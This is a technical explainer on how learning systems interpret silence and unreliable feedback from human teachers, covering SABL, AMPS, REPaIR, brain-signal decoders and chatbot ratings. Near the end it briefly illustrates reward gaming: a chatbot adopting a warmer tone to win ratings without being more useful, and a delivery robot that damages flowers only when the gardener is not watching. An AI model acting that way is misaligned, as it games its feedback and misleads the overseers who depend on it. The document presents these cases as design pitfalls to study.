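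The evidence for such a model is indirect. People track a learner's ability closely, as the ratings of the improving dog show, and they praise the learner less as it masters a task. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* extends SABL so that the probability of silence depends on an action's advantage, which shows that a Bayesian learner can use a related idea. However, most volunteers in the dog game kept the same strategy from the first half of a session to the second, so the extra flexibility would have helped only a minority.

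A designer who expects praise to fade could also follow COACH and ignore silence altogether. Loftin and colleagues' grid experiment showed that this makes learning less efficient with a reward-focused teacher. Most of that loss comes from actions the learner is still unsure about, whereas fading praise affects actions it has already mastered. A program could therefore interpret silence until an action has been rewarded several times, then ignore silence after that action and stop treating the action as correct only if the teacher punishes it.

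## What if the teacher was not watching or made a mistake?

The calculations so far assume that the teacher saw each run and judged it before deciding whether to respond. But a teacher may also be silent because she was reading a message when the dog ran past, or because she saw the run but was still reaching for the button when the next rat came in. Her silence then doesn't reflect a judgment of the run, but the learner's log records it the same way as a deliberate silence.

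### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians face a similar problem with questionnaires. Suppose that some questionnaires come back without an answer to the question about income. If the printer left the question off a few random copies, the gaps have nothing to do with income or anything else in the survey. The answers are "missing completely at random", and a researcher can leave them out without bias. If older people skip the question more often, but skippers earn as much as other people their age, the answers are "missing at random". The name is confusing, but it means that the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded, so she can correct for them by comparing people of the same age. If people skip the question because they earn a lot, the answers are "missing not at random". The chance of a gap then depends on the missing value itself, and adjusting for age doesn't remove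 the bias.

In training, the missing value is the teacher's judgment of the action. A reward-focused teacher's judgments are missing not at random, because she mostly stays silent when she judges an action wrong. This is the worst kind of missing data in a survey, but SABL can use it because the teacher's silence is evidence of her judgment.

| Why the teacher is silent | How her verdict is missing | What the learner can infer |
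|---|---|---|
| She ignores mistakes on principle | Not at random | The action was probably wrong |
| She glances at her phone now and then | Completely at random | Nothing |
| She tires as the session goes on | At random, given the time | Nothing, if the learner allows for the time |
| The dog moves too fast for her | At random, given the speed | Nothing, if the learner allows for the speed |
| She can't decide whether the action was right | Not at random | The action was probably a close call |
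| She has left because the dog is doing well | Not at random | The policy is probably good, but the latest action may not be |

Fatigue can mislead a learner that doesn't allow for it, although it looks harmless in the table. Metz and colleagues list exhaustion as one thing that a person's feedback can depend on. Suppose a tiring teacher stays silent after 10% of the first 100 runs and 60% of the next 100, whether or not the dog is right. The dog gets 40 of the first 100 runs right and 90 of the next. Within each half of the session, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect runs, but over the whole session she is silent after 58 of 130 correct runs (45%) and 12 of 70 incorrect ones (17%). A program that estimates one pair of silence rates for the session, as I-SABL does, would conclude that silence is 2.6 times as likely after a correct run and mistake her tiredness for approval.

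### A teacher who watches half the time

Now suppose that the reward-focused teacher from the earlier examples (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9, ε = 0.05) sees only half of the dog's runs, and chance decides which ones. When she is watching, she stays silent after 14% of correct runs and 86% of incorrect ones. When she isn't, she is always silent. Her overall rates are

after a correct run: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57

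after an incorrect run: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.93

The likelihood ratio of silence rises from 0.16 to 0.57/0.93, or about 0.61. One silence now lowers the probability of the chosen edge from 0.25 to 0.17 instead of to 0.05, and the learner needs nearly four silences to get as much evidence as it used to get from one. The teacher's rewards provide as much evidence as before.

SABL can represent this teacher without any change to the model, because setting μ+ to 0.55 and μ− to 0.95 gives exactly the same probabilities. Both values are above one half, so Loftin and colleagues' rule would class her as inactive. (They count unanswered actions, so they would measure 0.57 and 0.93, but the label would be the same.) The inactive group can therefore include conscientious teachers who have other things to do, and their silences are still informative.

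If a learner has estimated the rates from this teacher's behaviour, her random lapses reduce the information it gets but don't mislead it. A learner that still uses rates of 0.1 and 0.9 gives each silence almost four times the weight it should.

### When she leaves the room

When people stop watching, they usually miss several runs in a row. A teacher who answers the door might miss ten. SABL and I-SABL treat each silence as separate evidence, so ten silences after the same action multiply the odds that the action is correct by 0.61 ten times, or by about 0.007. If the learner was 99% sure that the action was correct, its confidence falls to 43%. It should have stayed at 99%, because the teacher saw none of the ten runs.

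Some of this damage would be hard to see in the dog game. Ten rats in a row usually come from several directions, so the damage is spread out and each of the twelve situations is affected only a little. In the 15-by-15 grid, every step affects the same estimate of which of 192 policies the teacher has in mind. Over ten steps, the odds of a policy under which every step was right would fall by a factor of more than 130 relative to one under which every step was wrong.

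The learner can avoid this by assuming that the teacher's absences last for several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the teacher is away for a whole stretch of steps, and otherwise she watches all of it. The table shows how much a run of silences should change the odds that the steps were all correct rather than all wrong.

| Silences in a row | If she looks away at random before each step | If she is away or watching for the whole stretch |
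|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.82 |

In the right-hand column, the evidence gets weaker after the second silence. Even a teacher who ignores most mistakes responds to some of them, so a long enough silence suggests that nobody is watching.

A button press shows that the teacher was present just then. If she has a 5% chance of leaving between one step and the next, a silence right after a press has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, close to the 0.16 for a teacher who never looks away. A silence in the middle of a long gap has a ratio near 1. Loftin and colleagues' model gives both silences the same weight. Adding a hidden variable for whether the teacher is present or away would fix this. Allowing for a teacher who has stopped responding protects a mastered action in a similar way, but here the teacher comes back.

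### Robots that check whether anyone is watching

A robot with a camera may be able to tell whether its teacher is watching. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* that earlier methods treat a lack of feedback the same way whether the teacher is absent or is watching and chooses not to respond. Their work builds on AMPS, an algorithm for household robots from *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018). A robot that is still learning to put away cups should not try out new movements when nobody is there to stop it.

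AMPS adds two lists to Advise, the algorithm from the Pac-Man experiments. One contains the actions the teacher has seen in each situation, and the other contains those she has praised more often than criticized. While she watches, the robot is equally likely to try an action she hasn't seen or repeat one she has approved. While she is away, it repeats approved actions in any situation where it knows one.

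The lists also separate two kinds of silence, although the paper doesn't present them that way. If the teacher watches an action and says nothing, the action is no longer new but isn't approved, so the robot avoids it while it has other options. If she misses the action, it stays new, and the robot may try it again when she returns. AMPS therefore treats silence from a watching teacher as mild disapproval, which suits a reward-focused teacher but would be wrong for a punishment-focused one.

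In simulation, a robot pushed a cup across a table to a marked spot near the edge. The simulated teacher responded to 90% of actions when attentive and to none otherwise. Over 100 attempts, AMPS earned 44% more reward than ordinary Advise when the teacher watched 20 of them, 26% more when it watched 50 and 6% more when it watched all 100. The trial with people was much less conclusive. The researchers excluded four of the 14 participants because of robot or human error. The other ten watched a real robot for 14 attempts and sat behind a curtain for six. AMPS earned slightly more reward in the session, but the p-value was 0.79. When the researchers continued the training in simulation, the advantage was larger, with a p-value of 0.085.

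The robot in that trial didn't have to detect attention, because the researchers fixed the periods in advance. In the 2019 study, an overhead camera looked for the red jacket each participant wore. The new version, Active AMPS, also asks for attention when no action in the current situation has received more praise than criticism and enough steps have passed since its last request.

Twelve people taught a robot to sort cups by colour while copying out lists of words at another table. Each person used three versions of the program, with twelve robot actions per version. When people could divide their time as they liked, they gave feedback on an average of 5.8 of the twelve actions, so a teacher who watches half the time is plausible. With Active AMPS, they gave feedback on 3.0 and copied 136 words instead of 77. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the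 robot learned, but twelve actions are probably too few to show one.

Someone standing in front of the robot may still be looking elsewhere, and the camera checked only before each action began. But a strategy-aware learner wouldn't need a perfect sensor. Suppose the reward-focused teacher watches half the time and the camera is right 90% of the time. A silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.26 when the camera reports that she is watching and 0.93 when it reports that she isn't. The learner would recover most of the information in her deliberate silences and nearly ignore her other silences.

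### Wrong buttons and late presses

Even an attentive teacher can press the wrong button. One participant in the dog game reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first. Loftin and colleagues could base their error rates (0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for the Turk workers) only on explicit feedback, because silence doesn't show whether the teacher misjudged the action.

This restriction can distort the estimate for a one-sided teacher. A reward-focused teacher who mistakes a wrong run for a correct one usually rewards it, which makes the error visible, but if she mistakes a correct run for a wrong one, she usually says nothing and the error goes unseen. With ε = 0.05, 11% of her button presses would be wrong while the dog is guessing, but only 1% once it is right 90% of the time. For a balanced teacher with equal silence rates, the figure would be 5% throughout. If the researchers estimated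 the error rate as the share of presses that were wrong, part of the gap between volunteers and Turk workers could come from their strategies and not from how careful they were.

The model also leaves out timing errors, which another participant said had confused the dog. Suppose the dog makes a correct run, but the teacher's reward arrives just after the dog has run the wrong way at the next rat. SABL records a silence for the correct run and a reward for the wrong one. If SABL is set up for a reward-focused teacher, the correct run loses 1.82 points when it should have gained 2.94, and the wrong run gains 2.94 when it should have lost 1.82. Each score is off by 4.76 points, compared with 2.94 for a learner that ignores silence, so interpreting silence makes the error from a late press about 60% larger.

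The faster the learner acts, the more the teacher's delay matters. *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020) warns that ignoring reaction time can make live training impractical, and proposes a system that includes a predictor of the teacher's next feedback. Loftin and colleagues suggest that averaging feedback over a longer period might help with timing errors in the dog game. TAMER does something similar, spreading each press over the actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

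Spreading works for a press because a press happens at a particular moment, while silence has no single moment to spread from. If responses can take 0.8 seconds, the learner must wait that long before counting an action as unanswered, and by then a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds has made about 24 more choices. The learner also shouldn't count each of those choices as a separate silence. A person who presses nothing for one second has withheld at most one response, but the robot's log contains thirty blank steps. Treating those steps as independent evidence would repeat the error from the case of the teacher who left the room, only over seconds.

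### Deciding which feedback to trust

SABL uses one error rate for every situation, but people's mistakes tend to cluster. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the example of a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can bend. She may recommend impossible movements near the limits and give good feedback everywhere else.

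Their program, REPaIR, checks feedback against a reward function for the task. For each action and the feedback it received, it remembers the highest total reward from any attempt that included them. Its trust in a piece of praise is

trust = (best total with this action − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

For criticism, trust is 1 minus this number. REPaIR keeps feedback if trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is below a lower one, and discards it in between. Suppose the best totals range from −106 to 94. If the best attempt with a praised action earned −98, trust in the praise is 8/200 = 0.04. This is below the lower of the two thresholds that the researchers used for Advise (0.05 and 0.35), so REPaIR turns the praise into criticism. If the best attempt had earned 54, trust would be 0.8 and REPaIR would keep the praise.

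The researchers compared REPaIR with Advise at ten fixed levels of trust in the teacher, using simulated teachers who were right in 0% to 100% of situations. When the teacher was right in 40% of situations, REPaIR beat all ten. At 60% and 80%, it significantly beat five. Beating five is a modest result, because five of the ten levels were below one half, which makes Advise treat praise as a sign that an action is bad. With two versions of TAMER and a perfect teacher, REPaIR did worse than at least half of the fixed levels.

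In a small trial with a real robot arm, the feedback came from an object detector that failed to detect a cup whenever the gripper blocked its view. REPaIR had the highest average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). REPaIR also needs a correct reward function, which the cartoon dog doesn't have. Without one, the dog can check a piece of feedback only by comparing it with the teacher's other feedback.

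Other methods try to learn despite the errors. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to predict from noisy feedback which actions are best, and report that it matched or beat the alternatives in simulation. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports successful learning in three tasks with up to 40% noise in the feedback. That much noise would severely handicap a learner that counts button presses as SABL does. At an error rate of 0.4, an average press moves the log odds in the right direction by about a thirtieth as much as at 0.05.

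### Teachers who disagree

A teacher can depart from a reference policy without making a mistake. In the Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, the learner did better with people's feedback than with the simulated teacher's, so a program that counted each disagreement between them as a human error would have relied on the less effective teacher.

Teachers can also agree on every action and still confuse the learner if they use different strategies. Suppose two owners share the training of one dog equally. One is reward-focused, with silence rates of (0.1, 0.9), the other is punishment-focused, with rates of (0.9, 0.1), and both have an error rate of 0.05. If the program doesn't know who is teaching, or combines their feedback under a single pair of silence rates, silence has a probability of 0.5 after both correct and incorrect runs, so it doesn't help the program tell them apart.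 If each owner logs in first, the likelihood ratio of silence after a correct run to silence after an incorrect one is 0.16 for the reward-focused owner and 6.1 for the punishment-focused owner.

People also differ when they have to respond. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate recordings of simulated robots, with 100 ratings for each task. Participants chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to recordings in which the robots had earned similar rewards. They may have been inconsistent or, as Kharyal and colleagues suggest, they may have cared about something the task's reward function leaves out. Having each person rate some recordings twice would help distinguish these explanations.

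Their method, R4, uses only the order of a person's grades, so it doesn't matter whether the top grade is 4 or 12. It takes one recording from each grade, predicts the total reward of each, ranks the predictions and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the grades. With the human ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than an earlier rating method in both tasks, and it performed only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. But the researchers trained separate models for each participant, so no model had to learn from people who disagreed with each other.

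Few methods are tested with people even this much. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, where people choose the better of two behaviours. According to the review, researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. The evidence on inattention and unreliable feedback is similarly limited. The AMPS analysis included ten people, the Active AMPS study included twelve, and the tests of REPaIR included none.

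## What do systems trained on user feedback today make of silence?

A person can train a robot by watching it while wearing a cap of electrodes. A program looks for the response her brain makes when she sees a mistake, and the designer has to decide how the robot's training should treat moments when the program finds no such response. Chatbot designers face a similar decision because most users never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

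### Reading mistakes from the brain

The brain's response to a mistake includes an error-related potential, a small change in voltage on the scalp. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after someone makes an error in a choice task, followed by a larger positive peak between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Similar responses occur when people see a machine make a mistake. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltage, and a program called a decoder estimates whether the response is present, after training on recordings of correct and incorrect actions.

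In this setting, silence means the decoder detected no error, not that the teacher chose to leave a button unpressed. Either her brain didn't respond or the decoder missed the response, and the learner can't tell which.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes two ways for a learner to respond when the decoder finds no error signal. The learner can treat the missing signal as no feedback and skip the step, or it can count the missing signal as approval. Many systems take the second approach. Poole and Lee describe a simulated robot arm that had to pick the middle one of five objects, and a robot that learned to look at the object it had chosen so that a person could guess which one it was. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a robot learned which hand gesture meant left, right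 or forward. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues, 2025), a program learned to recognize whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand.

| Task | Reward when the decoder detects an error | Reward when it detects none |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the middle object | −0.5 or −1, by severity | +1 |
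| Look at the chosen object | −1 | +1 |
| Learn the meaning of gestures | 0 | +1 |
| Recognize imagined hand movements | 0 | +1 |

These decoders detect only errors, so the learner can infer approval only when no error is detected. They therefore treat silence as a punishment-focused teacher would mean it, although few teachers in the dog game used that strategy. Some researchers have also looked for a positive signal. Poole and Lee report that one group could tell from EEG whether a simulated robot had just moved towards its goal or reached it, but nobody had yet shown that this works in other tasks.

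Whether silence scores 0 or +1 matters less than it seems. If a learner averages its rewards in a one-step task, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how it ranks the actions it has tried often. Scoring silence as 1 and errors as 0 therefore gives the same ranking as scoring them 0 and −1.

The choice of scores matters when the learner hasn't tried every action. Suppose the decoder misses 30% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and untried actions start with a value of 0. With scores of 1 and 0, a wrong action averages 0.3, so the learner chooses it over a correct action it has never tried. With scores of 0 and −1, the wrong action averages −0.7, so the learner tries another action. The gesture robot would probably have tried the alternatives anyway, because its algorithm, LinUCB, adds a bonus for actions whose value is uncertain.

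### What a missed error costs

A decoder can be highly accurate and still miss many errors. In *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Based on Error-Related Potentials*, a study of nine people, the decoder averaged 96.67% accuracy but caught only 69.31% of errors. Accuracy was high because errors were rare. The published averages are consistent with about 4% of the machine's choices being wrong, and at that rate a decoder that never detected an error would have been about 96% accurate.

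The decoder stayed silent after 97.77% of correct choices (μ+) and 30.69% of errors (μ−), so the person and decoder together form a punishment-focused teacher. Silence is about 3.2 times as likely after a correct choice as after a wrong one (0.9777/0.3069), while a detected error is 31 times as likely after a wrong choice as after a correct one. It therefore takes about three silences to balance one detection. A learner that scores each silence +1 and each detection −1 gives silence about three times the weight it should have relative to a detection.

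The averages hide large differences between people. For one participant, the decoder caught 91% of errors, and silence had a ratio of nearly 10. For another, it caught none, so silence gave no evidence that a choice was correct. During an earlier calibration stage, the average detection rate was only 45.83%, which counts as an inactive teacher under the one-half rule for teaching strategies. At that rate, the ratio for silence could not have exceeded 1.85, even without false alarms. In one person's calibration, 43.75% of the machine's choices were wrong and the decoder detected none of the errors, so a learner that treated silence as approval would have taken them all as approved.

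Missed errors can also get into the data that trains the rest of the system. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, some interfaces with more than two possible commands retrain themselves only on choices that produced no error signal, because a detected error doesn't show which command the person wanted. If such an interface is right 70% of the time and its decoder has the average rates above, about 12% of the examples it keeps will be wrong. That is much better than the 30% it would have without filtering, but the interface will learn from those wrong examples as if the person had confirmed them.

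Poor error detection can greatly increase the number of tries a learner needs. In a one-step task where silence earns a reward of 1 and a detected error earns 0, a correct action averages μ+ and a wrong one averages μ−. The learner can eventually tell the two actions apart if μ+ is larger than μ−. If the decoder classifies 90% of both correct and wrong actions correctly, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. At 60%, they are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner needs over forty times as many tries to separate them equally well, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

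Kim, Kirchner and colleagues' study used the better kind of decoder. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on errors and on correct actions, was 91% in simulation and 90% with a real robot, with seven people in each test. The real robot learned the gestures correctly with brain signals as its only reward. In follow-up studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, how well the robot learned correlated strongly with how well the decoder worked (coefficients of 0.87 to 0.97).

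Results with weaker decoders are mixed. Poole and Lee describe a simulated navigation task in which brain signals helped when decoding accuracy was above 65% and did worst near 60%. That learner also received a simple reward from the task itself, so it didn't depend on the decoder alone. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues assumed perfect detection, using the known correct answers in place of decoded errors, so their experiment can't show how weaker decoders affect learning. Their learners did reasonably well with most of the nine people in a public dataset but, even without missed errors, performed close to chance with two. The researchers say they are now testing the effect of detection errors.

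Missed errors don't occur at random, either. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) found that decoding accuracy varied more for erroneous moves than for correct ones, and that this difference depended more on the move than on the person watching. It would therefore be too simple to give each person one rate of silence after correct moves and another after errors. Some mistakes may regularly go undetected, and a learner that treats silence as approval will keep making them.

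The teacher's state of mind also affects the feedback. Achanccaray and colleagues report one experiment in which a harder mental task weakened people's error signals, and another in which the signals weakened as some participants got bored in the second half of a maze task. Suppose boredom lowers the share of errors that a decoder detects from 70% to 30%, while the decoder still stays silent after 95% of correct actions. The average reward for a wrong action then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the learner appears to be improving even though only the teacher's attention has changed.

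Giving people a second way to respond can make up for a weak decoder. In a study where a robot chose targets for drilling, the decoder detected error signals with an average accuracy of only 54%, measured with two people. The supervisor could also correct the robot with hand gestures, read by muscle sensors, and 97.3% of the final targets were correct. The 97.3% is for the combined system, so it doesn't show that the robot could have learned from the absence of an error signal.

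### Two experiments with a simulated robot arm

Two studies from 2025 replaced the yes-or-no decision with a probability. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a goal without hitting the objects around it. If the decoder put the probability of an error at p, the learner received a reward of 1 − p, on top of the task's own rewards for success and penalties for collisions. A later study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used

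total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α sets the weight of the brain signal. An action that the decoder rates as 10% likely to be an error earns 0.9 under the earlier rule and 0.4 under the later one, before weighting. Both count the unlikely error as approval, but the later rule gives 0 when the decoder is undecided at 50%.

The two rules differ by half a point per step. If every episode lasts equally long, the difference adds the same amount to every policy's total and doesn't affect which policy is best. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a reward of 1 − p encourages the robot to delay, because it earns more reward for each extra step without a detected error. The dog in the garden had the same incentive to walk in circles collecting rewards. The episodes in the earlier study lasted 1,000 steps, so delaying may not have been a problem there.

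The brain signal appeared to help in both studies. In the earlier one, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts late in training, compared with 54% for a learner with a detailed hand-written reward and none for a learner with only the task's basic rewards. The later one varied the weight α:

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
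| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the learner did worse than with no brain signal but had the fewest collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a strong signal amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the robot overcautious. In the earlier study, however, returns were best at 0.7, the highest weight tested. The later paper doesn't discuss this difference. The success rates in the table have standard deviations between 0.32 and 0.45, so the exact ranking of the weights is uncertain.

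A more basic problem with both experiments is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. The papers describe feeding these recordings to the decoder in sequence, but they don't explain how the recordings corresponded to what the arm had just done. If the sequence ran regardless of the arm's movements, the extra reward was noise and the improvement needs another explanation. If the researchers played recordings of brain responses to errors when the arm made a mistake, they must already have had a way to identify its mistakes, which was supposed to be the human's job. Either way, the studies provide little evidence about how a robot would learn from someone watching it.

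The probability p also isn't necessarily 50% when the decoder has no information about whether an action was an error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* notes that errors are usually rarer than correct actions in the training data, which biases the decoder. If a fifth of the training examples were errors, a decoder that learned only this error rate might set p at 20% for every action. The formula of Kim, Shin and Jang would then reward every action with 0.3α, so the learner would receive approval only because errors were rare in the training data.

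A designer could avoid this by asking how far the decoder moved from its starting point. In odds form:

evidence for an error = [p / (1 − p)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where b is the share of errors in the decoder's training data. When p and b are both 0.2, the result is 1 and the learner should change nothing. If p falls to 0.1, the result is 0.44, which counts moderately in the action's favour. This is the likelihood ratio that SABL would use, provided that the decoder's probabilities are accurate.

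### A decoder that always answers

A decoder can also classify every moment as good or bad, which leaves no silence to interpret. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube. The recordings were made with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures slow changes in blood flow in the brain. Some participants had watched the robot and others had steered it with a controller. Unlike the recordings in the robot-arm studies, these came with a record of what the robot was doing at each moment.

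The simplest decoder labelled each action as optimal or not. The program then adjusted its learning by an amount that depended on the label and the decoder's confidence. Adjusting the estimated value of each action helped most, while adjusting the reward, as the EEG studies did, had little or no effect. The program benefited only if it received the brain data early in training, before its success rate had risen much above 20%.

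The decoder's labels don't necessarily match what people thought. Santaniello and colleagues trained it to predict whether an action agreed with a near-optimal policy, and they acknowledge that the participant may have judged the action differently. If a participant was happy with a slow but careful movement, the training data could still label that movement a mistake.

To test how much the brain signal contributed, the researchers flipped the decoder's answers at random with increasing probability. Performance fell towards that of a learner without brain signals, which they take as evidence that the signal was responsible for the gains. But when they flipped half of the answers, which made the good-or-bad labels random, performance fell only to that of a decoder with three labels. With people who only watched, that decoder still beat the baseline in most conditions. Part of the gain may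 therefore come from the adjustments themselves. Chance is another possible explanation, because each learning curve averaged only five runs.

Random flips also mix missed errors with false alarms. To measure what silence contributes, a researcher would need to raise the number of each while keeping the other constant.

### Do these systems learn their teachers' habits?

None of these brain-signal systems appears to estimate a teacher's silence rates while learning the task, as I-SABL does. In the robot-arm studies, each participant's decoder learned only from the other eleven participants. The researchers trained the gesture robot's decoder on the teacher's own signals, but they did so before she began teaching and didn't model how often it missed her errors. Poole and Lee describe a system that comes closer. It stores feedback only when its estimate of what the person thinks of an action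 is certain enough, and otherwise requests more, but it doesn't measure the person's habits in giving feedback.

Adding strategy awareness to an EEG system should be fairly easy. Most of these systems need a calibration session in which the designer knows which actions are wrong, so she can count how often the decoder stays silent after correct and incorrect actions. SABL can use those rates directly. I-SABL could start from the same rates and revise them if the teacher got bored. The learner would then treat a missed detection as weak approval if the teacher was attentive and as almost no evidence if the teacher was tired.

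### When most users rate nothing

Unlike these teachers, chatbot users hardly ever give feedback. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 6% of the time.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated | 18 | 6 | 24 |
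| Not rated | 882 | 94 | 976 |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only a tenth of the answers disappointed users, but a quarter of the ratings are negative because unhappy users are three times as likely as others to leave a rating.

Silence does little to correct this picture. Its likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04, which raises the chance that the user was satisfied from 0.900 to about 0.904. By the rule for the dog game, these users count as inactive teachers, with μ+ = 0.98 and μ− = 0.94. Treating an unrated answer as approved would usually be correct, but only because most answers were good.

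The company could correct the ratings if it knew the two response rates. Dividing 18 by 0.02 gives 900 satisfied users, and dividing 6 by 0.06 gives 100 dissatisfied ones. The company can't work out these rates from the ratings alone, because 18 and 6 could also come from equally responsive users of a worse chatbot. It could estimate the rates by asking randomly chosen users whether the answer helped and comparing their replies with the ratings users leave on their own.

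With millions of answers, even a tiny change in the amount of silence would be easy to detect but hard to interpret. If the chatbot got noticeably worse and satisfaction fell from 90% to 85%, the number of unrated answers per thousand would drop from 976 to 974. If satisfaction stayed the same but the share of happy users who left a rating rose from 2% to 2.2%, perhaps because the thumbs-up button was moved to a more visible place, the number would drop to 974.2.

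The style of an answer can also affect the response rate. Suppose the chatbot adopts a warmer tone that satisfies no more people than before, but 4% of the satisfied users now press thumbs-up. With 36 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, the negative share falls from 25% to 14%. A learner trained to improve its ratings would adopt the warmer tone, even though the answers are no more useful. Dividing by the old response rates wouldn't correct for this, because it would give an estimate of 1,800 satisfied users out of 1,000.

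Some training methods can use such ratings directly. KTO, for example, trains a language model on separate answers labelled good or bad, and doesn't need a person to compare two answers to the same question. An unrated answer has no label, so the designer has to leave it out or invent one. If she labelled every silence in the example as good, the training data would contain 994 good answers and 6 bad ones. The 94 dissatisfied users who pressed nothing would count as satisfied, and the bad share would fall from the true 10% to 0.6%. Leaving the silences out would give a bad share of 25%. Both figures are far from 10%, and a better estimate would require the response rates.

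A chatbot would have trouble learning each user's habits instead. In the example, someone who receives 100 answers leaves 2.4 ratings on average, which is far too few to estimate two silence rates, particularly when nobody knows which unrated answers were good. The chatbot could start with the average habits of all users and adjust them slightly for each person, but most people would provide almost no data for the adjustment.

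A user's next message may be more informative than the missing rating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of satisfied users and half of dissatisfied ones rephrase their question or correct the answer. If a user does neither, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability that she was satisfied rises from 0.90 to 0.94. A missing correction is more informative than a missing rating because dissatisfied users are much more likely to write one. Users who close the window need separate treatment, since some got what they came for and others gave up.

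### Ignored suggestions and unseen rewards

When a code assistant suggests the next few lines, a programmer can accept them with one key or keep typing. Accepting works like a reward, and rejecting usually takes no action, so silence is usually evidence against the suggestion, as it is with a reward-focused teacher. A learner that treated silence as approval, as the brain-signal systems do, would conclude that programmers liked nearly everything it offered.

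When a programmer ignores a suggestion, this is only weak evidence that it was useless if she was looking elsewhere or it vanished before she could read it. Suppose she accepts 60% of the useful suggestions she reads and 10% of the useless ones. The likelihood ratio for ignoring a suggestion she has read, comparing useful with useless, is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If she reads only one suggestion in five, the ratio for all ignored suggestions is 0.88/0.98, or 0.90. The assistant could learn more by recording how long each suggestion stayed on the screen and giving little weight to those that disappeared almost at once.

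A reward can also exist without the learner seeing it. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for the extra time it takes to drive round a flower bed, or 10 points for the flowers it ruins by driving across. The robot can measure the time itself, but it learns about the flowers only if the gardener is there to report the damage. If it records a missing report as zero, then on the gardener's days off it sees a loss of 1 point for driving round and no loss for crossing, so it learns to drive round only when the gardener is there.

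A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a sequential task. Researchers call it "monitored" when rewards are sometimes unobservable. The learner then has to distinguish "no reward" from "reward not seen". On the gardener's days off, it should still apply the 10-point penalty for the flowers that it learned on other days, because her absence doesn't change that penalty.

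The same distinction matters in a system that treats the absence of an error signal as approval. If an electrode comes loose, the decoder may stop finding errors, and the robot will then earn a reward for every action. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues started recording only after an automatic quality check showed an acceptable signal from every electrode. Repeating that check at each step would let the learner discard the steps where the signal failed.
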